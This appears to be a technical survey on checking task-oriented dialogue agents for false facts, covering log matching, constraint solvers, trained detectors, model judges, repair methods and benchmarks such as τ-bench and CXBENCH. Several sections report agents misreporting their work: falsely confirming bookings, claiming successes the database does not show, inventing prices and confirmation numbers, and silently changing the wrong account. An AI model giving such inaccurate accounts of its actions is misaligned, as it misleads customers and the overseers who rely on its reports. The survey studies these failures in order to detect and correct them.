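Comparing a reply with the lookup result won't catch a false "nothing found" if the query itself was wrong, because the two will agree. To find the error, the checker must reread the request in the conversation and run a new query, such as one for cheap Spanish food.

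Checkers differ mainly in how they make the comparison:

| Checker | How it decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Code compares the values in the draft with stored values | Finding the claims in free text |
| Solver | Code tests whether all the values satisfy a set of rules together | Finding the claims, and writing the rules |
| Trained detector | A small model, trained on examples, labels text as supported or unsupported | Errors unlike those in its training |
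| Model judge | A large model reads the records and the draft | Delay, and verdicts that vary between models |

### Matching claims with a log of tool calls

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a checker that compares replies with a log. The program that runs the tools writes a "receipt" for each call, with the tool's name, the number of results and the main facts. A cryptographic signature prevents the model from forging one. (A log that the model has no means of changing would probably serve just as well.) The model tags each claim in its reply with the receipt that supports it, and code applies simple tests:

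- A reply that mentions a tool call needs a receipt for that call.
- A stated count must equal the number of results.
- "Nothing found" requires a result count of zero.
- A stated value must equal the stored one.

Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated replies, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. The checker caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies, and added about 12 milliseconds of delay.

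The checker missed 12% of the wrong counts and 9% of the false "nothing found" replies. Comparing two numbers is trivial, so most of those misses presumably came from errors in reading the reply. In Chinese, for example, the program sometimes misread numbers written in units of ten thousand. Models also left out the tags in 8% to 15% of replies. Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, so the 91% is best treated as an upper estimate.

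### Three Spanish restaurants, then Beirut

Matching each claim separately can't catch "Beirut is cheap and serves Lebanese food" in reply to someone who wants Spanish food, because record R3 supports every word. Labruna and colleagues (2026) check the whole conversation by treating it as a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem, like Sudoku, has variables, a list of possible values for each, and rules about which values can occur together. In a conversation, the variables are the words that name a slot value or a number of records, and the rules follow six patterns.

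| Pattern | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A value must belong to the right slot | "A restaurant in the …" takes an area, not a cuisine |
| C2 | Mentions of the same thing must have the same value | The cuisine in the answer matches the one in the request |
| C3 | Values of one slot within a sentence must differ | "Cheap or moderate", not "cheap or cheap" |
| C4 | If the system says there are none, no record may match | "There are no Turkish restaurants" |
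| C5 | If it says there are some, at least one record must match | "We have many cheap restaurants in the centre" |
| C6 | If it gives a number, exactly that many records must match | "There are two Spanish restaurants" |

In their example, a user asks for Spanish food. The system replies that there are three Spanish restaurants, one cheap and one moderate, and asks about price. The user wants a cheap Spanish restaurant in any area, and the system offers Beirut.

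The word "three" breaks C6, because only Taberna and Espana serve Spanish food. "Lebanese" breaks C2, because the user asked for Spanish. Changing "Lebanese" to "Spanish" would make the reply describe Beirut as cheap and Spanish, which matches no record. C5 therefore requires changing the name to Taberna, the only cheap Spanish restaurant.

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the rules, does this automatically. It lists the valid combinations and picks the one closest to the actual conversation. Here it changes "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish", and "Beirut" to "Taberna". A live system would have to leave the user's words and its own earlier replies unchanged, because only the current draft can still be edited.

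C2 is the hardest rule to apply. Labruna and colleagues define it for mentions with the same slot and the same value, but "Spanish" and "Lebanese" are different values. A checker must first establish by other means that the offer is supposed to answer the request, because the same pair of values appears when a user changes from Spanish to Lebanese food or when the system openly suggests an alternative.

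The test used 108 pairs of a MultiWOZ conversation and a small database. Half were consistent, and the other half contained randomly changed values.

| Source of the values in the conversation | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| MultiWOZ's human annotation, whole conversation | 91.6% |
| The same annotation, one turn at a time | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 75.9% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% |

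Replacing the human annotation with GPT-4o led to about 17 fewer correct verdicts, although the rules and the solver stayed the same. Extraction is therefore the weak point here too. Even the 91.6% may be too high, because Labruna and colleagues first removed about 10% of the conversations as inconsistent, and they used the solver to help find them.

### Filling in masked conversations

Labruna and colleagues also used the solver to test language models. They blanked out the slot values in 950 MultiWOZ conversations and asked four models to fill them in from a database. GPT-4o and o1 each made only 14% of the conversations fully consistent. GPT-3.5 scored 11% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 3%, below the 6% from always choosing the slot's most common value.

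These numbers don't mean that GPT-4o gives a consistent answer to only one user in seven. The blanks also cover the user's turns, so the model has to guess what the user wanted and make the rest of the conversation fit. Each conversation has about ten blanks, and one wrong value makes the whole conversation count as wrong. A model that filled each blank correctly 82% of the time, independently, would get all ten right in only 14% of conversations.

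Some of the conversations also seem impossible to complete. Labruna and colleagues group them by number of valid solutions, and the groups with at least one solution contain only 744 of the 950. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction*, Labruna and Magnini (2024) found no valid solution for 56 of 131 conversations, and GPT-3.5 scored zero on all 56. If the 206 missing conversations also have no valid solution, no model could have scored above 78%, and GPT-4o completed about 18% of the conversations that had one.

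The instructions can make it even harder for the model to answer correctly. In one conversation from the earlier experiment, the system has to say that the area has no restaurants serving a certain type of food. This is true only of a type missing from the database, but the prompt tells the model to fill the blanks from the database. GPT-3.5 wrote "european", which was listed in one of the two records.

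Errors about the records explain only part of the low scores. When Labruna and Magnini dropped all three rules about the database, GPT-3.5's score rose from 15% to 23%. The other 77% of conversations still broke a rule about slots or about agreement between turns.

### Building a database in order to query it

When the reference is a text, such as a refund policy, there is no table to query. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents TeQHallu, which adapts TeQoDO's method of building an SQL database from text. TeQHallu calls a model five times per check. The first three calls build the database. In the fourth, the model writes queries for the claims in the reply. In the fifth, it compares the query results with the text and with its own initial judgment, then gives a verdict and an explanation.

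In one example, the text gives the typical cost of building a second floor as $100 to $300 per square foot, but the reply states that the text doesn't give the cost. The query returns the figures, so TeQHallu flags a contradiction. Wrongly telling a user that a restaurant search found nothing is the same kind of error.

Vukovic and colleagues tested TeQHallu on RAGTruth, a dataset of model-written answers, summaries and business descriptions with human labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an F1 of 61.6 when it judged each reply directly and 71.3 with TeQHallu. Splitting the reply into claims without using a database gave 65.7. When code made the final comparison by strictly matching record identifiers, the score dropped to 39.7, so the database helped only when a model interpreted the results.

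The database itself can be missing facts. Vukovic and colleagues inspected 150 databases and found that 22 left out information from the source. A booking system that already stores its restaurants in a table avoids this problem and can skip the first three calls.

### How many alarms would be right

TeQHallu's results on task-oriented dialogue are weaker. They come from DiaHalu, a dataset that experts labelled for hallucinations. Its task-oriented part has 210 conversations, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote by playing both the user and the system. The labelled faults include false statements and incoherent or irrelevant replies.

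With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TeQHallu had a precision of 58.9% and a recall of 57.3%. In other words, about six in ten alarms were right, and it caught just under six in ten of the faulty conversations. These percentages, together with those of the other checkers, fit only one total, 75 faulty conversations and 135 sound ones. That makes it possible to work out the false alarm rates:

| Checker | Faulty conversations caught, of 75 | False alarms, of 135 | False alarm rate |
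|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 23 | 8 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 73 | 125 | 93% |
| GPT-4 with TeQHallu | 48 | 42 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with TeQHallu | 43 | 30 | 22% |

Without the database, Gemini flagged 198 of the 210 conversations, so its high recall means very little. TeQHallu corrected this over-flagging and led GPT-4, which had flagged few conversations, to flag more.

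A live system would have a much smaller share of faulty outputs than DiaHalu's 36%, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 5% of outputs are faulty. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are then faulty and 950 are sound:

| Checker | Alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Faulty outputs missed |
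|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 72 | 21% | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 928 | 5% | 1 |
| GPT-4 with TeQHallu | 328 | 10% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with TeQHallu | 240 | 12% | 21 |

With Gemini and TeQHallu, about 12% of the alarms would be right, and about 2% of all outputs would be undetected errors, down from 5% without a check. These figures are only illustrative, because the scores are for whole conversations and a single reply may be easier or harder to judge. With Basu's detection rate of 91% and false-alarm rate of 4%, just over half of the alarms would be right, but those rates were measured on planted errors.

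DiaHalu also doesn't test whether replies match a booking system's own records, which is the comparison that matters most to such a system. TeQHallu built each database from the conversation being checked, so it could only find contradictions within that conversation. If the system called Taberna moderately priced throughout, the database would list it that way even if that was wrong. Building one database from all of MultiWOZ beforehand lowered the F1 slightly, from 58.1 to 56.8, but only 87 of the 210 conversations were based on MultiWOZ.

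### Detectors trained on examples of errors

A small model trained to recognise errors is much cheaper to run than five calls to a large one, but it needs examples of errors to learn from. Pan and colleagues made theirs from existing conversations. For each correct output in MultiWOZ, they took outputs from other conversations as candidates and scored each one:

hallucination score = relatedness to the input − similarity to the correct output

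The highest-scoring candidate became the example of a wrong reply. For instance, if a user wants a cheap guesthouse and the right reply is "What area of town?", the method picks a reply saying there is nothing in that area, which is on topic but wrong.

Their Task-oriented Hallucination Detector (THD), a small classifier trained on such pairs, correctly judged 85.2% of the replies in a constructed test where half were deliberately wrong, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4. The results were different on the 500 real ChatGPT outputs per module that people had labelled. The last column, calculated from the error rates of the four modules, shows the accuracy of a checker that never flags an error.

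| Output | THD | GPT-4 | Never raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 95.9% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Dialogue state | 82.7% | 81.9% | 83.0% |
| Action | 70.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| Reply | 81.4% | 77.1% | 82.4% |

Both detectors were less accurate on replies than a checker that approves everything. They may still have caught some errors, because a false alarm lowers accuracy as much as a missed error does. Pan and colleagues conclude that the detector does comparably well on real examples, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether it would be useful.

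*ToolHACE* suggests that trained detectors do very well on errors like those they learned from and much worse on others. GPT-4o, without training, had an average F1 of 65 at judging whole replies. ModernBERT, a small text classifier, scored 95 after training on the paper's dataset but only 58 after training on another dataset, RAGTruth. The score of 95 may partly reflect patterns left by the program that planted the errors. In an early version of the data, 99% of the replies that offered an impossible action ended with a phrase beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have found them from that phrase alone. The researchers removed that clue and another based on length.

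They also had four small models write replies from correct tool results, and used larger models to identify 2,155 faulty ones:

| Fault | Share of faulty replies |
|---|---|
| Leaves out something the user asked for | 32.7% |
| Adds unsupported information | 29.8% |
| Claims or offers an action that no tool can perform | 23.3% |
| Contradicts a value in the tool result | 14.2% |

A checker that only compares values would therefore miss most of these faults. A checker also needs the list of available tools and the log of calls to catch false confirmations, and the user's question to detect omissions.

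Developers can already add a trained detector to a live system. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, an open-source checker that reads the user's question, the tool result and the reply. One model marks words that seem unsupported. Another compares each marked phrase with the tool result and labels it supported, contradicted or impossible to determine, which removes some false alarms. A separate classifier lets HaluGate skip requests that need no facts, such as a request for a poem.

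The model that marks the words has an F1 of only 59%. vLLM reports that it misses nearly half of the hallucinated words and that a third of its alarms are false. The second model can remove false alarms but can't recover words that the first one missed, so HaluGate is better suited to catching some errors with little computation than to confirming that a reply is free of them.

In *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues worked with customer-service conversations from four large brands. They point out that detectors built on public datasets ignore delays and don't handle small talk or questions, which can't be checked against records. Detectors transfer badly, so a company would do well to label some of its own conversations before relying on a detector.

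### Large models as judges

A large model needs no training to act as a judge, but some models are much stricter than others. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) had three models judge RAGTruth answers, including 176 that people had labelled free of hallucinations. Qwen-2.5-32B accepted 26% of the 176, Llama-3.1-70B accepted 22%, and Gemma-2-27B accepted 2%. A detector had wrongly flagged all 176, so they were probably harder than average. Even so, a system that used Gemma as its judge would block nearly every reply.

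Smaller questions seem to make a judge more reliable, as in Labruna and colleagues' 2024 experiment with GPT-4o. A checker can narrow the question further, from a single exchange to one claim and one record. For example, exact matching can't determine whether "won't break the bank" contradicts price = cheap, but a model almost certainly can. Code can check names, numbers, times and booking references, so the judge only has to check paraphrases.

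### Checking a reply against written rules

Some false facts concern rules instead of records, as with Air Canada's refund policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker for these cases that uses formal logic to compare a reply with a policy the customer has defined. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own figure, and it covers only correct responses. A checker that approved every reply would score 100% on that measure, so the share of false replies caught is more important.

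A logical check is only as reliable as the policy it uses. AWS acknowledges this in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), which introduces tools for improving policies. AWS's documentation gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the checker may mark the claim as valid.

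This method suits a refund policy with a few clear conditions. A rule could state that a bereavement refund must be claimed before travel, and the checker could reject a reply that promises a refund for a later claim. Checking a restaurant's price is simpler with ordinary code and a database query.

### Repairing the draft

Once a checker finds an unsupported claim, the system can delete, replace or rewrite it. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared these repairs on 916 answers that their detector had flagged. A model estimated the probability that each claim was supported, and any claim below 50% was repaired. The table shows how many claims remained and how many answers the Llama judge still marked as faulty.

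| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text, or else delete it | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it, or else replace or delete it | 79.3% | 70.5% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in this order, although the difference between replacing and rewriting was too small to be reliable with Llama. Deletion removes the most errors partly because it removes the most text.

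During repair, the system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that people had labelled clean. The model that checked claims caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but 60% of the claims it flagged were fine according to the human labels.

A replacement can be true and still make no sense. One answer made an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambience, and the program replaced it with a sentence about the menu being too scattered and overwhelming. This is easier to avoid with a database, because each claim belongs to a field and code can look up that field's correct value. If the draft describes Taberna as moderately priced, the code can replace that with "cheap" from the restaurant's record.

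After a wrong value is replaced, the rest of the sentence may no longer fit. Some claims, such as "Taberna costs a little more, but it's worth it", contain no value to replace. In these cases, the system can ask the model for a new draft, giving it the claim, the record and the reason the check flagged the claim. The system should check the new draft too. Mulakkayala and colleagues accepted a rewrite only if it introduced no new names, numbers or dates and passed the original check.

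In *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, Huang and Mueller (2025) tested regeneration on τ²-bench. A model scored every message and tool call by the agent, GPT-5, before it took effect. If the score was low, the agent tried again with an explanation of the problem, and the new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange an item for a wool coat, and the agent started to look up a fleece jacket. After a low score, the agent told the customer that no coats were available and mentioned the fleece jackets as an alternative.

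Cleanlab, which published the test and sells the scoring service, reports that this method and handing over to a person reduced failures by half in the best case. The figure for handing over counts only the conversations that stayed with the agent, so a system could do very well on it by sending every difficult customer to a person.

It is useful to check the tool call as well as the reply. If the agent books the wrong restaurant, a check of the final message comes too late to prevent the booking, and a message that accurately confirms the wrong booking would pass.

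### Delay and fallbacks

How long a check takes depends mostly on whether it calls a large model. HaluGate typically adds 76 milliseconds, and at most 162 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while a GPT-4 judge takes two to five seconds, according to vLLM. TeQHallu makes five calls one after another, which together use more than five times as many input tokens as a single verdict.

Many chat systems show each word as the model writes it, so a user could read "I've booked Taberna" before the system has checked whether it's true. Amazon's checker accepts only complete replies. A restaurant reply is short enough to hold back for a moment, and the system could show a neutral message such as "Checking availability" while it waits.

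False alarms matter less if flagged replies are easy to replace. In the illustration above, TeQHallu with Gemini would flag 240 of 1,000 outputs, of which 211 would be sound. Sending all 240 to a person would defeat the purpose of the system. If the program instead sends a template filled from the record, a false alarm only makes the reply sound stiffer.

HaluGate lets the developer choose whether to block a flagged reply, add a warning to it or only log the problem. A warning is a poor choice for a booking, because the user can't tell which part of the reply is wrong. The program can instead check whether the booking exists and state the result in a fixed sentence. For search results, it can list the matching records, and if the user asks about a terrace, it can reply that it has no information. A person needs to step in when the program can't establish the facts, for example when a payment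 went through but the booking system returned no reference.

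## Testing whether false facts still reach users

Checks on draft replies miss some errors, so a team still has to measure how many false facts reach users. Most standard scores for task-oriented dialogue measure how useful the system was, and a system can score well while contradicting its own records.

### Inform and Success

Papers that use MultiWOZ usually report Inform, for offering a suitable place, and Success, for also giving the details the user asked for.

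Researchers often compute Inform and Success on delexicalised replies, before code fills in the values. Suppose a user wants a cheap Spanish restaurant and its phone number, and the system writes "[name] is a good choice, and the number is [phone]." For Inform, the scoring program looks up which restaurants match the dialogue state and checks them against the goal. For Success, it only checks that the reply contains [phone]. The reply contains no actual number, so the score stays the same if the user later receives Espana's number instead of Taberna's. It also stays the same if the model adds "[name] has a lovely terrace".

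When a system writes values directly in its replies, an extra step must replace those values with placeholders before the usual program can score the replies. If that step replaces any phone number with [phone], the program counts a wrong number as correct.

### Slot error rate

Slot error rate compares the values in a reply with the values it should contain:

slot error rate = (missing values + extra values) / required values

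Suppose the system should state four values from record R1: Taberna, Spanish, cheap and centre.

| Reply | Missing | Extra | Slot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Taberna is a cheap Spanish restaurant." | centre | – | 25% |
| "Taberna is a moderately priced Spanish restaurant in the centre." | cheap | moderate | 50% |
| "Taberna is a cheap Spanish restaurant in the centre with a lovely terrace." | – | – | 0% |

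A wrong value counts as two errors here, although some programs count it as one. The terrace doesn't count as an error, because the program searches only for values of known slots. The program can also miss swapped values. "Taberna is moderately priced and Espana is cheap" has a slot error rate of 0% because it contains both names and both prices, even though both prices are wrong.

The first reply is only incomplete, while the second is false, so a team that cares about false facts should report missing and extra values separately. It should also take the required values from the records rather than from the system's chosen action, which may be wrong.

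### Contradictions and additions

Labruna and colleagues' 2024 experiment scored replies separately for agreement with the database and for the absence of additions. The terrace reply agrees with the database but adds a detail, while "There is no cheap Spanish restaurant" contradicts the database without adding any. A combined score would hide this difference. GPT-4o, the judge, was less reliable on additions, so its accuracy also needs to be checked separately for each score.

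### τ-bench and its successors

These scores all measure replies, while τ-bench, the benchmark of simulated retail and airline services, measures the agent's actions. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools. A language model plays the customer, with private instructions about what the customer wants. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct tool calls would have produced. The agent may reach that state through any sequence of actions.

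Several successors keep this design. τ²-bench adds telecom support, where the customer also has tools. τ-Voice moves the conversations to speech. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds a banking service whose rules are spread over roughly 700 linked documents, so the agent has to find the right rule before applying it.

Comparing databases is a good way to catch false confirmations. Advani found that language models acting as judges systematically miss cases where an agent reports a success that the database doesn't show. A judge can also approve an accurate reply when the transaction is wrong. In an example from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), an agent told a customer that a purchase had earned 155 loyalty points. The number was right and the judge accepted it, but the agent had run the checkout twice, and the balance in the database was 310.

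The comparison has the opposite weakness for statements that don't change the database. If a customer asks whether a fare includes a bag, the database should stay the same, so the agent passes whether it answers yes or no. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Matter of TASTE* that τ-bench can check what the agent communicates, but that most tasks leave these checks out of the main score.

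The table applies the measures to four errors. The entries follow from how each measure works.

| Measure | Wrong price | Invented terrace | False confirmation | False "nothing found" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform and Success, on placeholders | Missed | Missed | Often missed | Lowers the score |
| Slot error rate | Caught, unless two values are swapped | Missed | Missed | Caught if the required values are right |
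| Agreement with the records | Caught | Missed | Caught only with the booking records | Caught |
| Absence of additions | Not its purpose | Caught | Caught only with the booking records | Not its purpose |
| Final database | Missed | Missed | Caught if the user wanted a booking | Caught only if it prevents a booking |

### Successful runs that contain false statements

Cao and colleagues measured how often agents pass τ-bench while breaking a rule or misinforming the customer. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent in each conversation followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data correctly, told the truth about its own actions, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A stricter success rate counts only the runs that passed τ-bench and had no fault on any of these six points.

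| Agent | Retail, τ-bench | Retail, strict | Airline, τ-bench | Airline, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successful conversations had at least one fault, depending on the agent and the service. Some faults, such as taking an action the policy forbids, are not false facts. For the airline, false statements about the policy, the data or the agent's own actions made up 54% of GPT-5's faults, 67% of Kimi's and 69% of Mistral's. Mistral misreported data in 55% of all its airline conversations, inventing prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. GPT-5 did so in 1%, and its false statements were mostly about the policy.

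Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags for each agent. Few of the flags were wrong, but this check does not show how many false statements the judge missed.

The ordinary success rates are less certain. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The simulated customer can also cause errors. In some of Cao and colleagues' runs, it confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action. The unchanged database happened to count as a success.

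### Scores in 2026

Strong models have nearly solved parts of τ²-bench but still struggle with banking. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first at 99.3%. On banking, ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) reports 25.5% for GPT-5.2 in March 2026 and 37.4% for GPT-5.5 in May. An undated Artificial Analysis ranking, which calls the test τ³-Banking, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%.

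A high score on the original τ²-bench tasks may be a poor guide to performance in harder conversations. Keren and colleagues generated new tasks for the benchmark's three services by choosing varied sequences of tool calls and having a model write a request around each. They also made the customers vaguer and added misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the original tasks and between 28% and 61% on the new ones.

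None of these figures measures how often an assistant states false facts. CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, comes closer because it has separate hallucination tasks, in which the agent lacks a tool or information it needs. Its leaderboard gives the share of tasks that a model passed in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5 on the ordinary tasks (80% against 66%) but worse on the hallucination tasks (48% against 60%).

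### What repeated runs reveal

τ-bench reports consistency as pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. A related score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. In Cao and colleagues' retail test, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of single attempts, and it solved 58% of tasks in all four attempts and 92% in at least one. The difference, 34% of tasks, is the share that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

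Under the strict criterion, which also requires a conversation without faults, GPT-5 solved 24% of tasks in all four attempts and 87% in at least one. It therefore succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 63% of tasks. A tester who sees one faultless conversation for a task learns little about how the model will handle the next customer with the same request.

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups:

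| Group | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes or rewording, each divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence with its actual success, in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how serious the breaches are |

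Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs per task, four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score should be read alongside accuracy.

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and on the 26 airline tasks without known errors. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, although accuracy rose considerably. Many models did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach.

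Tool faults hardly lowered accuracy, although models in the earlier experiments invented values after failed lookups. The experiments used different measures, and an agent that retries a failed call and completes the booking still counts as accurate here, even if it told the customer something false in between. Most of the injected faults were also ones an agent can recognise, such as authentication errors, and the earlier experiments found that unmarked faults do more harm.

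Companies may need agents to succeed many more than four times in a row. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, described in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026), checks the records an agent leaves behind and tests whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each try would do this only 36% of the time.

### An audit of customer-support conversations

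In *SALMONN-duo*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked directly for false facts in spoken customer support. In their system, a small speech model talks to the customer and passes some requests to GPT-5.2, which has access to the tools. They tested it on a simplified version of τ-Voice and compared it with GPT-realtime-1.5, a commercial voice model. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 100 tasks.

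GPT-5.2 also served as the auditor. It received the policy, the conversation, and every tool call with its result, and its instructions were fairly strict about evidence:

- Only the policy, the customer's earlier messages and tool results available at that moment can support a statement.
- The agent's own earlier statements don't count as evidence.
- One important false statement fails the whole conversation, even if the agent corrects it later.
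- Omissions and broken rules don't count, and the agent gets the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

| System | Tasks passed | Conversations with a false fact | Passed despite a false fact, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | 64% | 55% | 19% |
| SALMONN-duo, basic training | 57% | 83% | 40% |
| The same, passing on every request | 65% | 78% | 43% |
| SALMONN-duo, rewarded for truth and following policy | 63% | 62% | 25% |
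| The same, with a penalty for needless requests to GPT-5.2 | 64% | 72% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. If 64% of conversations pass and 55% contain a false fact, the two groups add up to 119%, so at least 19% of conversations must be in both.

Passing every request to the stronger model, GPT-5.2, reduced the share of conversations with false facts only from 83% to 78%, and helped less than rewarding truthful replies. The small model still had to put GPT-5.2's answers into words, and Yu and colleagues found that it often made statements inconsistent with them.

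Yu and colleagues don't report a comparison between the auditor's judgments and human ones, so the exact rates are uncertain. With 100 conversations, the 55% also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Rates from different audits are comparable only if the audits use the same rules. *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, allows reasonable general knowledge, such as standard check-in times, if no tool result contradicts it. The SALMONN-duo auditor may use only the supplied evidence. The sentence "Check-in usually opens 24 hours before departure" could therefore pass the first audit and fail the second. The stricter rule is better for a company answering from its own records, because its check-in times may not be standard.

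### Missing and altered steps

A conversation can mislead a customer even if every sentence in it is true. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who disputes a bank transaction by phone. If the bank requires written confirmation, a US regulation obliges it to say so and give the address. Two agents can file identical disputes, but if one doesn't mention the written confirmation, its customer won't know that it is needed.

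CXBENCH has 120 tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Code checks the order of steps and the agent's permissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the wording, including whether it contains misleading promises. Seven models each attempted every task once.

| Result | Runs, of 840 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 582 | 69.3% |
| Correct outcome and correct process | 116 | 13.8% |
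| Correct outcome, faulty process | 466 | 55.5% |

The two best models, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, passed both checks in 22% and 21% of tasks. With 120 tasks each, the 95% intervals run from about 15% to 30%, which is too wide to show which model is better. The 55.5% mostly measures how often agents left out or mishandled something the rules require, and these faults don't necessarily involve a false fact.

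Of the 466 faulty runs, 329 failed only the judge's check, so the results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. One expert reviewed 120 runs from the benchmark's development, and the judge agreed with the expert on 88% of them. The published figures imply that the judge passed 33 of these runs and that the expert found 10 of those 33 faulty. Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra changed the share of runs that passed both checks by less than one percentage point, but two models can miss the same errors.

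In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can detect such departures from a procedure. They had a model simulate 2,134 conversations that followed a written workflow. They then restarted each conversation from four points and, at each point, tried four faulty instructions to the agent: follow another task's workflow, choose the wrong steps, pursue another goal, or give in to a competing demand, such as confirming every detail. This produced 16 altered copies of each conversation, for a total of 36,278 conversations including the originals.

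In one illustration, a user wants to view an apartment and gives a name. The agent should ask which apartment, but instead says "Your viewing is booked!" In a live system, the agent would have skipped a step and falsely confirmed a booking.

Thirty people checked a sample and recognised the planted fault in 91% of the altered conversations. When they looked for a fault that wasn't there, they reported it 8% of the time. The detectors then had to find the turn at which each conversation went wrong.

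| Detector | Average distance from the right turn | Altered conversations flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step model, turn by turn | 1.9 turns | 95% | 16% |
| Five language models, without the workflow | 4.5–6.5 turns | 72–83% | 10–30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with the workflow | 1.8 turns | 94% | 21% |

The step model groups similar turns together, learns from correct conversations which group tends to follow which, and flags unlikely transitions. It needs little enough computation to run during a conversation. It probably benefited from training on conversations from the same simulator as the test conversations, and real customers are less predictable.

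DIALFORK measures how well detectors work, not how often agents skip steps. A restaurant system with a written order of steps can check most of them with ordinary code. The detectors are more useful to a company that has thousands of recorded conversations but no written workflow.

### A test for the restaurant system

The following procedure combines these methods for a system that answers from its own database:

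1. Write requests that match one record, several records and none. Include Turkish food, a restaurant called Taverna, and a question about a terrace, for which the right response is to admit that the system has no match or no information.
2. Change the database between runs. Make Taberna expensive, move Espana to the north, and add restaurants with made-up names. A model that relies on facts from its training will then give wrong answers.
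3. Inject lookup faults, including timeouts, partial lists and missing values that the tool labels "ok". Add a second customer with the same name and postcode.
4. Run every request several times, with different wordings and more than one model playing the customer.
5. Use code to compare the final database with the expected one, and the names, prices, counts and references in each reply with the records. Leave paraphrases to a model judge.
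6. Have people read every reply that the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes.
7. Report false facts per reply and per conversation, by type of error, together with the share of tasks the system completed.

Tests that change the database work best as paired runs. The tester asks for a cheap Spanish restaurant in both runs, but the database lists Taberna as cheap in the first and expensive in the second. The system should offer Taberna in the first run and find no match in the second. If it offers Taberna both times, the model is not using the record or the lookup is returning old data.

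The second customer is there to expose a lookup that returns only the first match, as τ-bench's does. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test of that lookup with a different model playing the customer. Agents silently changed the wrong account in 10% to 15% of those conversations, but never did so when the lookup returned every match. Because the result held with a different model, it is less likely to depend on how one model plays the customer.

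People need to read some of the replies that the judge passed, because any false facts it missed will be in those replies. In the CXBENCH review, the judge passed ten faulty runs, and a reader who checked only flagged runs would have missed them all.

The last step requires both rates because false facts can cluster in a few conversations, so neither rate can be calculated from the other.

### How many replies to check

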